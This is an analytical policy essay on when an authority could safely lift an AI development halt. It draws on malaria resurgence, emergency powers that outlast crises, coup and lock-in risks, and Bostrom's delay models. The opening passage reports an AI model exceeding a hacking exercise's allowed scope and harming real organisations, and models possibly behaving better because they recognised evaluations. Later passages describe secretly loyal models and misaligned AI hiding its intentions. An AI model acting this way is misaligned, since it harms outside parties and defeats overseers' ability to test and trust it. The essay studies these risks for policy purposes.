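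The people who run the tests already disagree about what good behaviour shows. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the exercise allowed in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. If two expert organisations can't agree about one exercise, an authority would struggle to draw conclusions from a whole record of good behaviour.

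None of this shows that the models are dangerous, because a model might recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. A model that thinks it is in a test might even behave worse, since it may believe that nothing it does is real. In the four break-ins Anthropic described, evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation.

Good results are still some evidence of safety. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as an earlier model. But the company cautioned in a later revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company would very likely have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment, but lists as a limitation that test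 awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An authority considering whether to lift a halt can test only the weaker systems that the halt allows, and Anthropic's report lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Much of the good news would also come from companies with products to sell or politicians with an election to win, so the authority should give their announcements less weight than the same findings from someone with nothing to gain.

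### How malaria came back

Public health has a long record of what happens when people relax controls because the controls have worked. In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) searched the medical literature for cases where malaria rose again after a control programme had reduced it, and found 75 in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Experts had attributed 68 of them (91%) at least partly to a weakened control programme. Changes that helped malaria spread, such as migration or new irrigation, contributed to 44, and resistance to drugs or insecticides contributed to 24.

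Spraying houses with insecticide reduces malaria infections, but it usually doesn't change the local conditions that let the disease spread. If those conditions remain when the spraying stops, infections tend to climb back towards their old level. A halt on AI could work the same way. It would keep dangerous systems from being built, but it wouldn't make them any safer to build unless researchers used the time to work out how to do so safely.

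Sri Lanka is the most dramatic example. It had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946 and, after a spraying campaign, just 17 in 1963, 11 of them caught abroad. The authorities stopped spraying the next year, following the standard plan for eradication, and by 1969 the country had 538,000 cases. Weak surveillance and the movement of miners and farm workers made the resurgence worse. Cohen and colleagues note that several countries withdrew mosquito controls on WHO's guidance when transmission had apparently stopped, although some lacked the surveillance to keep it from resuming.

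Success also weakened programmes that nobody had meant to end. In Swaziland malaria became so rare during the 1950s that people no longer saw it as a public health problem. By the end of the 1960s funding cuts had reduced the control programme's staff from 36 to seven, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. After Mauritius was officially certified as having eliminated malaria, it stopped regular testing and cut back mosquito control. A natural disaster then allowed the disease to return. *Resurgence of malaria in the Amhara Region, Ethiopia (2014–2024)* describes a marked rise in transmission since 2018, soon after years of decline had encouraged officials to launch an elimination strategy. The paper suggests that earlier success may have reduced vigilance.

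The 91% is the share of known resurgences that followed a weakened programme, so it doesn't measure how often weakening a programme leads to a resurgence. The evidence about causes is also thin. Only 16% of the causal claims that Cohen and colleagues collected came with a detailed argument or analysis, although weakened programmes were still the most common explanation among that 16%.

In the same review, only four of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria later saw a resurgence. Some of the countries that stayed free of it, such as Taiwan, had conditions in which it could easily have spread again. Ending emergency measures is therefore not always a mistake, but it is hard to tell whether a threat has been eliminated or only suppressed while the measures are still in force.

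### Can an authority take the declaration back?

Someone might object that governments can reverse a mistaken declaration, as they often reverse other decisions. Malaria offers some support for this. After Madagascar's health authorities stopped both spraying and preventive treatment, the disease came back rapidly, but they brought it under control again by reintroducing the insecticide DDT. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* reports that malaria surged in Uganda after a successful programme of spraying and bed nets ended, and that control recovered once spraying resumed. Liberia's health workers likewise contained the Ebola flare-ups that followed the country's first declarations.

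Withdrawal saved people who would otherwise have caught malaria later, but not those who had already died of it. The objection works about as well for AI harms that build up slowly and visibly. If a company runs a faulty model on its own computers, a regulator can order it to switch the model off. If a rise in AI-assisted fraud or hacking shows that the authority relaxed the rules too soon, it can tighten them again, and most victims will recover.

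The objection is much weaker when a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can copy them, and no government can recall every copy. The same goes for a dangerous method that has become common knowledge. A new halt could still limit what people do with the weights or the method, but it would have to be stricter than the old one.

The objection fails altogether for an existential catastrophe, because dead people can't reinstate a halt, and a misaligned system with lasting control over humanity could prevent survivors from doing so. Withdrawal would have to come before the catastrophe, so it can affect only the third link in the chain, and only if people notice the mistake and respond faster than the danger develops.

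Reversing a premature declaration could take at least 19 months, even if the public believes an authority that has just been wrong. That is how long it would take if monitors needed seven months to discover that something was wrong, as Anthropic did with its January incident, and governments then needed a year to agree on a new halt and get inspectors back into data centres. The new halt would come too late for any system that could do irreversible harm before then. If the efficiency of AI methods kept doubling every eight months, it would also have increased about fivefold by that point, so restoring the old ceiling on computing power would allow AI projects about five times as powerful as the ones governments had originally banned.

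An authority that wants to rely on withdrawing its declaration can prepare to do so. It could keep the chip records and a core of inspectors after lifting the halt, and write the conditions for a new halt into law in advance. It could also lift restrictions in stages, starting with those easiest to restore. It would then allow developers to run a new model on a few closely watched computers early on, and to publish its weights only at the last stage.

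## Emergency powers and central control that outlast the danger

An authority that keeps its inspectors, chip records and legal powers after lifting a halt can more easily correct a premature declaration. But these can also be used to control people, and whoever holds them may find reasons to keep them. A country that declares the risk period over too late can therefore lose some of its freedom. If a small group also controls very powerful AI, the loss might be permanent.

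### How temporary powers become permanent

The first known emergency provisions belonged to the Roman Republic, according to *State of Emergency*, a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. In a crisis, one of the two consuls who headed the government appointed a dictator to deal with it. The dictator had to step down when the task was finished, or after six months at most. The office fell out of use after about three centuries. In 82 BC the general Sulla, who had just won a civil war, revived it without a time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Nobody in Rome could enforce the old limit because nobody could defeat either man's army.

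Many modern emergencies also have a time limit, but the people who hold the powers can often extend it themselves. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, after militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. Under US law, such an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and every president since Carter has renewed this one. The latest renewal, in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), extends it to November 2027. President Trump's one-sentence justification was that relations with Iran have not returned to normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the January 1981 agreements that freed the hostages.

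Iran is an imperfect example of a danger that has passed. In March Trump (2026) also renewed a separate Iran emergency that dates from 1995, and PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026) describes a blockade that was under way by late November. A president could easily defend some emergency powers over Iran on current grounds. But a yearly review that a president can pass by citing agreements from 45 years ago doesn't test whether the danger persists.

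People who work under emergency measures come to depend on them, including inspectors with careers to protect and firms that make their living by selling monitoring equipment. A company with a licence profits when the rules keep unlicensed rivals out, so it may come to defend restrictions it once opposed. Many of the people who would gain from ending the measures, such as patients who need a drug not yet developed, don't know they are losing anything. Officials also know that they may take the blame for a disaster if they end the measures too early, but that nobody is likely to blame them for one more needless renewal.

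A change of government may not restore the old limits. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney point out in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) that new leaders have less reason to restore them while still trying to secure their own position.

Governments can also keep emergency powers by citing new threats. Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary declared a series of emergencies from 2015 onwards, first over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine. The government often used the resulting powers for purposes unrelated to the crisis, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. An AI emergency would be especially easy to prolong, because the technology changes so fast that officials could always point to a newer risk.

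Critics may also lose the means to object. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Orbán rule by decree indefinitely and allowed prison sentences of up to five years for some reporting about Covid-19, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* recounts. After Turkey's failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan's government used a state of emergency to jail more than 40,000 people, dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut down 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority. In an AI emergency, secrecy could silence critics without any arrests. If a government classified the most advanced safety research to keep it from rival countries, outsiders couldn't check its claim that the danger persisted.

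Emergency powers may continue after an emergency officially ends. While Turkey was under emergency rule, Erdoğan's government pushed through a new constitution that replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one. Emergency rule ended in 2018, but the new constitution has since allowed Erdoğan to govern by decree. An authority could likewise declare the acute risk period over and keep its powers over AI on a different legal basis.

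### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

Turkey and Hungary might be unusual, because most countries that declared a state of emergency in recent decades did not become dictatorships. *State of Emergency* reports that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, and that 99 were under one in early May 2020.

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), put the figure at 75%. The researchers accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. They measured erosion with data from V-Dem, a research institute that collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. In the first version, those data showed 54 cases in which a democracy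 eroded substantially or broke down.

These percentages describe relative risk. Suppose a democracy has a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year. An increase of 75% would raise that to 3.5%. If each yearly risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of a decline over that period would be about 30% instead of 18%.

The figures don't establish that emergencies cause the decline. Riots and armed conflict can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also damage democracy directly. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency as a convenient first step. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this in the first version of their paper, where they compared a state of emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and also make it worse.

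Comparing emergencies with different causes helps separate the effect of emergency powers from the effect of unrest. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Declaring an emergency over man-made events within the country was associated with a decline in democracy, but declaring one over a natural disaster was not. If emergency powers were harmful regardless of the cause, some decline should have followed natural disasters too. Part of Lührmann and Rooney's result therefore probably reflects the conflicts that led to the emergencies.

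Other researchers disagree about natural disasters. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, found that repeated disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, particularly in states that struggle to respond to public grievances. It attributes this mainly to emergency measures, which can be hard to reverse. An AI emergency would be hard to classify as either a natural disaster or a domestic conflict, because it would be man-made but wouldn't necessarily set the government against its own citizens.

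The amount of power granted in an emergency also seems to matter. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, examined how long countries took to regain their earlier civil liberties and quality of institutions after 850 emergencies. A fair share recovered very quickly, while others took a long time or may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. This finding is more useful for designing AI measures than an average effect, since legislators can choose how much power to grant. But it is a correlation, and countries that write sweeping emergency powers into their constitutions may be ones where leaders would overreach anyway.

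Natural disasters are a somewhat better test, because governments cannot cause earthquakes to gain power. Between 1990 and 2011, disasters tended to kill more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, after accounting for how many people each disaster affected. But the pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so something else about these countries may explain the higher death tolls.

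Legal limits help only if leaders obey them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, or roughly one in seven. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government broke the rules for declaring it, exceeded its powers, or continued it past the legal time limit. Autocracies broke the law more often than democracies. However, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were more likely in democracies during the pandemic. Voters who fear for their lives may tolerate abuses they would normally punish, and a credible threat of extinction could frighten them more than Covid-19 did.

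Together, these studies make it likely that emergency powers sometimes speed up a decline that has other causes, but they can't show how likely an AI emergency would be to do so. Neither can the Israel Democracy Institute's comparison of Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela, India and South Korea, because it covers only countries where democracy had already declined. The institute stresses that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

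### What each AI measure would give to whom

The powers behind an AI halt differ greatly in how much damage they could do after the danger had passed.

**Licensing** lets a regulator stop a project. A developer would have to make a detailed case that its next system was safe, and the regulator would approve or reject it. Officials could abuse this power by favouring politically connected companies or by delaying a critic's application until the critic ran out of money. But the regulator would not control any powerful AI. Carlsmith compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building them. Several companies could keep competing, and one that thought a decision was unfair could take the regulator to court. If licensing outlived the danger, people would lose useful products and pay higher prices, but they could still change the law in the usual ways.

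Chip tracking lets governments see who has computing power and where. Some proposals would also restrict chips to connecting with approved machines or running at limited speed. Whoever controlled those functions could remotely cripple a company's data centre, or another country's. The United States and a few allies would gain the most, since their firms dominate the supply chain. The controls would also tend to expand. As methods improve, smaller projects become capable of building dangerous AI, so the controls would have to extend from a few large companies to universities and ordinary businesses.

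**Surveillance of research** gives security services access to what scientists are thinking about. An algorithm can begin as a few pages of notes, so to be sure that nobody was working on a forbidden one, officials might have to read private messages and question researchers about unpublished ideas. They could easily use the same access against journalists or political opponents. Carlsmith thinks a government that made some AI research illegal could deter most of it at home, as governments already do with research on chemical and biological weapons. It is much harder to be highly confident that no secret project exists anywhere in the world. He guesses that a large coalition could manage for at least a few years with controls on computing power alone, so a short halt might not need this kind of surveillance.

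**A single state project** gives the government its own AI and the power to forbid others from building theirs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States might create one. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials. By taking the necessary computing power for its own project, the government could in effect ban large training runs elsewhere without formally nationalising any company. It is uncertain whether a president could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

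**An international project** divides that control among several governments. This offers some protection, because a member that suspected another of abusing the project could object or withdraw. But if the members agreed among themselves, there would be no rival project or higher court to turn to. People in countries outside the project would have the least say.

### Why international restraint tends to centralise AI

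Carlsmith thinks some forms of restraint don't concentrate power. A company that drops out of the race doesn't centralise power, and domestic regulation doesn't have to either. A national regulator can act as an intermediary between competing companies because they can show it their trade secrets with reasonable confidence that it won't pass them on.

No such neutral party exists between the United States and China. Suppose both joined a halt and an international body had to approve each new system. To judge whether an American system was safe, the body's staff would probably need to know a great deal about how it worked. American officials would expect some of the staff to pass this on to China, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about the United States. If either country also had a secret project, the leaked methods would speed it up and shorten how long the halt could last.

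The two countries could avoid the problem by sharing everything, perhaps in a joint project, but the country that is ahead would have to give up its lead. Or one country or coalition could become strong enough to impose restraint on the others while approving its own systems. Either way, the people who decide which AI is allowed may also end up controlling the most powerful AI. Governments could instead ban all further development, with no process for approving any system. That would avoid sharing secrets, but it would leave no way to end the halt.

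If China could steal American AI methods anyway, the United States would lose little by sharing them, and a jointly run approval system would be easier to accept. Carlsmith also hopes that AI might help inspectors verify a system's safety without revealing how it works. He worries most about one country or coalition, even a democratic one, using AI-powered military dominance to enforce restraint. Such a halt would be especially dangerous to prolong because the countries living under it would have no way to end it.

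### Could a pause become indefinite?

Some critics of an AI pause argue that governments would extend it by default. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out. The United States never banned new nuclear plants, but its nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules.

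An AI pause might be even harder to end. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions, so a pause that required proof could last for decades. Each extra year would add to the overhang, giving governments more reason to fear lifting the pause. People with other worries, such as losing their jobs to AI, would also have a reason to defend the pause.

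Other moratoria have ended quickly. Biologists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed it once they had agreed on safety rules. The 2014 moratorium on certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous was also temporary. Countries would have a far stronger incentive to end an AI pause than a ban on human cloning, because AI could make them much richer.

The same incentive would make a long pause harder to enforce. The price of computing power has halved every two to three years. If an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, progress in hardware would cancel the increase within about seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten that time. Governments could also restrict hardware research, but each new restriction would require more inspectors and more intrusive powers. The critics conclude that a pause of more than a few decades might require something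 close to a global police state, and that the distrust it created could persist after the pause ended.

This argument is much stronger against a 30-year pause than against a three-year one. What the law requires for lifting the pause also matters. Legislators could ask for evidence that the remaining danger is smaller than the harm from waiting. That standard is demanding, but research might one day meet it, whereas research might never produce strict proof.

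### AI-enabled coups and lock-in

A ruler who wants to seize or keep power has always needed other people's help. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law, banned political activity and ordered soldiers to take over the National Assembly. Large crowds protested, parliamentary staff resisted the takeover, some members of the security forces hesitated, and the attempt failed within a night.

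Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs to persuade people who might refuse. The leader could deploy systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could also train a model to have a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed until the army relied on it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

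Under central control, exclusive access would be official policy. While the danger lasted, there would be a safety reason for this policy, since wider access might let someone cause a catastrophe. Once the danger ended, it would mainly give the leaders an advantage over everyone else. They could also use their AI to write persuasive arguments for keeping access exclusive.

Such a takeover could itself be an existential catastrophe, because a locked-in dictatorship would ruin humanity's prospects even if everyone survived. Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, lost a war, or lost the support of the people who carried out orders. A worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies to defeat it. Its AI could watch for the first signs of organised opposition, and might keep following the founder's instructions long after the founder's death. No one knows whether a regime could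 last indefinitely this way. But the harm from declaring too late could be as irreversible as the harm from declaring too early, which weakens any argument that waiting is always safer.

The risk adds up over time. If each year of exclusive control carried a 1% chance of a permanent takeover, the chance over 20 years would be about 18%.

Some people who fear misaligned AI give little weight to this danger. Carlsmith suggests they may think permanent authoritarian rule is nowhere near as bad as extinction, or they may doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence well enough to rule with it. He doesn't think either reason justifies setting the danger aside. The doubt about control has some force while alignment remains unsolved, because a dictator who built a superintelligence would probably lose control of it too. But it no longer applies once researchers know how to make AI do what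 its owners want. Solving alignment would therefore end the danger of misaligned AI but make the danger of authoritarian rule more serious, just when an authority would have to decide whether to lift its controls.

### Would less control be safer?

Unrestrained development could also concentrate power. A company or country that won the race to superintelligence might gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, with no inspectors or treaty to restrain it. Carlsmith notes that a slower pace might give societies time to build better checks on whoever controls AI. Even governments that don't worry about misalignment might join a halt to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. While it held, a halt would keep superintelligence away from would-be dictators. A halt is therefore not the only threat to freedom, but this doesn't justify leaving one group in exclusive control of a system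 that already exists.

Governments could also divide oversight among several bodies. Carlsmith suggests independent institutions, transparency requirements and sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. For a state project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal auditors, a way for staff to dissent anonymously, and a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to block the training of new models. Leaders would plan for the period after AGI from the start, and a specialised team would prepare for an attempted power grab from inside the project.

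Some evidence suggests that checks of this kind work. Peltz found abuse of emergency powers less likely in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government. But Bjørnskov and colleagues found unlawful emergencies more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, perhaps because leaders who expect the chamber to refuse bypass it. Sunset clauses have a similar weakness. The Iran emergency would expire every year, but the president who holds its powers always renews it. It would be harder to prolong if someone else had to agree, or if each renewal needed a larger majority than the last, as the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed.

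MIRI, which wants a ban on frontier AI development, agrees that the monitoring should end one day. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* argues that it can't, because given enough time, researchers would probably find much more efficient ways of building AI, or someone would manage to evade the ban. MIRI also thinks that keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would be a poor choice and would probably require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. It would prefer to use the time the ban provides to increase human intelligence through biotechnology, until researchers are capable enough to build superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

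This answers people who think MIRI wants a permanent ban, but it gives little reassurance that the monitoring would end on time. Carlsmith expects such a plan to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the technology and the enhanced people would then have to do the research. Turkey's government made sweeping powers permanent after only two years of emergency rule. Carlsmith also points out that the enhanced researchers might want power for themselves. Someone would have to decide when they were intelligent enough, and less intelligent officials might find that very hard to judge.

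## Lives and benefits lost by waiting too long

A halt that outlasts the danger does harm even if it threatens nobody's freedom. Patients will die of diseases that safe AI could have cured, and everyone else will miss out on better health and higher incomes. Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote early about the risks of superintelligence, has tried to work out when these losses outweigh the extra safety from waiting.

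His models, like most others that economists and philosophers have built for this purpose, concern the launch of a superintelligence that nobody has yet released. They therefore apply much better to lifting a halt than to ending controls on AI that may already be developing cures.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is, how fast surgeons are improving, and how much better the patient's life would be afterwards. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI development sometimes use, because someone who declines to play Russian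 roulette is safe, whereas people who decline to build superintelligence still die. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year.

In his simplest model, people can launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they have about 40 years left to live on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

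(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever p is below about 97%.

The general formula follows from the fact that someone with a constant yearly risk of death m can expect to live 1/m more years. Let m₀ be the yearly risk without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let v₀ and v₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. Launching is better when (1 − p)v₁/m₁ is greater than v₀/m₀, or

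p < 1 − (v₀m₁)/(v₁m₀).

The limit would rise to 98.6% if life after the launch were twice as good as life now, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives without making them better.

The 97% comes almost entirely from the assumption of 1,400 years. It is also only a break-even point for average life expectancy. At a risk of 96%, everyone would almost certainly die at once, but the 4% chance of living 1,400 years would still bring the average to 56 years. Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom himself points out that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

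Hardly anyone proposes to wait forever. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI because they expect that a rushed attempt to build it would kill everyone and so deliver no benefits. Bostrom accordingly uses his more elaborate models to examine how long people should wait.

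### How long to wait

Suppose that researchers reduce the risk of a catastrophic launch by the same fraction every year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime who would have lived to benefit from it. Let r be the rate at which the AI risk falls, which is about 0.105 if researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year. Another year of waiting then saves a share rp of people from dying in the launch. It costs the lives of a share m₀(1 − p), the people who die of ordinary causes that year but would have survived a launch. Those who wait also get a year of ordinary life, which is worth m₁ when measured as a fraction of life after the launch. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

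rp > m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

In other words, people should wait while the AI risk falls faster than the background risk of death accumulates. Setting the two sides equal gives the risk at which they should launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With 40 years of remaining life, m₀ is 2.5%. If researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to 19%. If they remove half of it each year, waiting achieves more, so the best time is when the risk is about 3%. If they remove only 1%, it is best to launch at 69%, because waiting longer would lose more lives than it saved.

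Bostrom calculated the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of his results:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
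| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but still makes progress. A long delay is unnecessary if research is very fast, and if research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait with little improvement in safety.

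However, the model overstates how many people die during a short delay. Its yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are decades from dying. Carlsmith instead uses the actual figure of about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, or 0.75%.

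If researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, putting 0.75% into Bostrom's rule lowers the risk at which the launch should come from 19% to 6%. From a starting risk of 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. The best delay would really be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But much of the apparent case for launching within months comes from a simplification about when people die.

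Other assumptions matter most when safety research is slow. With a starting risk of 50% and 1% of the risk removed each year, launching now is best in Bostrom's basic model. If people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again, and if extra years of life lose value as lives get longer, the best delay is 4.4 years. When researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, the best delays in the same four versions are 9.4, 11.3, 6.7 and 8.4 years. An authority would therefore learn more from a good estimate of the speed of safety research than from settling the finer questions about how to value a long life.

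### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already applied the same rule to humanity as a whole. The background risk is then the yearly chance that humanity dies out from causes a superintelligence could prevent, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Call this b. Humanity survives in the end if it lasts until the launch and the launch goes well. Waiting raises the chance of both happening as long as the probability of a safe launch grows, in relative terms, by more than b a year. With steady safety progress, people should launch when

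p = b/(b + r).

If b is 0.1% and researchers remove 10% of the AI risk each year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 1%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes roughly 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. Both calculations use the same starting risk and speed of research, so nearly all of the difference comes from whether the authority is trying to protect the lives of existing people or the survival of humanity.

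Binder worried that governments may care more about their own survival than humanity's. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch an AI once the risk from launching fell to about 9%, long before it fell to the 1% that would be best for humanity. Publishing a new safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% could then increase the danger, because it might lead that government to launch when everyone else would benefit from waiting.

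Many readers objected that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. Carlsmith calls this a glaring moral omission in a decision about humanity's entire future. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit argued that even people who care only about the living want things that life expectancy doesn't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that his paper works out the implications of one moral view, which he doesn't endorse as the whole truth. He also argued that governments give much more weight to their present citizens than to people who might be born in thousands of years.

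Bostrom himself made the opposing case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), showing that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, delaying that future by one year would lose a billionth of it, whereas reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it in expectation. The reduction would therefore be worth a delay of up to ten million years. If nothing else mattered, an authority could hardly ever wait too long to declare the acute risk period over.

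But Bostrom points out that the longer humanity waits, the greater the chance that civilisation is destroyed before anyone builds superintelligence. Carlsmith assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year, which adds up to roughly 10% over a century. If safe superintelligence would remove this risk, each year of delay reduces humanity's expected future by a thousandth rather than just a billionth. A one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk would then justify a delay of about ten years.

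Carlsmith combines the two background risks into a test of whether delay is worthwhile. Delay must reduce the AI risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future generations receive. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years when the starting risk is high, though perhaps not for decades. For example, if researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, they cut a 20% risk by two percentage points in the first year, but later cut a 2% risk by only 0.2 points. The test has to use the current rate of progress, because a halt that passes at first may fail later. This is also why Carlsmith opposes continuing a halt until someone can formally prove that AI is safe.

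These figures can also go into the threshold formula, where L is the cost of a needless further year of emergency measures and E is the harm that waiting would avert if the danger persists. Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent every death and that a mistaken declaration would kill everyone. If only people alive today count, L is 60 million lives and E is at most 8 billion, about 133 times L. The authority should then declare the period over once the probability that the danger persists is below about 0.7%. If the whole future counts, L is 0.1% of that future and E is at most all of it, or 1,000 times L, so the threshold is about 0.1%.

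Counting future generations therefore makes the authority's standard about seven times stricter. This is much less than one might expect, because future people lose their lives if either AI or a pandemic during a needless halt kills everyone. Both thresholds would be higher if another year of waiting could avert only part of the harm.

The 0.1% is a guess, and the threshold depends on it. If superintelligence removed only a tenth of the background risk, the ratio would be 10,000 to 1. Carlsmith thinks the years after superintelligence is created could still be dangerous, partly because it may create new threats. But weaker AI might help more people make biological weapons during a halt. If that raised the preventable risk to 1% a year, the ratio would fall to about 100 to 1, and waiting for 99.9% confidence would be too cautious.

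### Setting a policy instead of a date

Choosing a launch date in advance makes little sense if researchers will later learn more about the danger. Bostrom therefore built a model with safety tests. At the start, the decision-maker knows only that the system's risk has one of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely. Safety research reduces the risk over time. Each time it has removed another fifth of the remaining risk, researchers test the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then a policy with a launch time for each possible sequence of test results.

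In one version, the system already exists, and researchers make fast progress for about 16 months before slowing down. Under the best policy, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. A fixed date can't adjust to the risk in this way. A law that lifted a halt in 2035 regardless would lift it too late if the danger had passed by 2030, and too early if the danger lasted until 2040.

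The tests can make the launch safer or riskier. In the same version, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another version, where later safety research is faster, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both versions, testing does better overall than a fixed date by Bostrom's measure, because it reduces both needless waiting and reckless launches.

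An authority learns little from such tests once the risk is fairly low. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80%. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a system is the safer of the two by only 1.125, and doubling those odds would take six passes in a row. Distinguishing a risk of 1% from one of 0.1% would take far more tests, and these are the levels that matter if future generations count. Bostrom also leaves out dangerous systems that recognise the tests.

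A policy that responds to evidence helps only if the people in charge follow it. Bostrom warns that people may postpone the launch endlessly, thinking "not today" at each new date, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Endless postponement can happen even if everyone is consistent. Old and seriously ill people gain most from an early launch because they are the least likely to survive a long wait. If officials are always healthy and middle-aged, they may reasonably prefer to wait a few decades. By then, younger officials will have replaced them and will have the same reason to wait.

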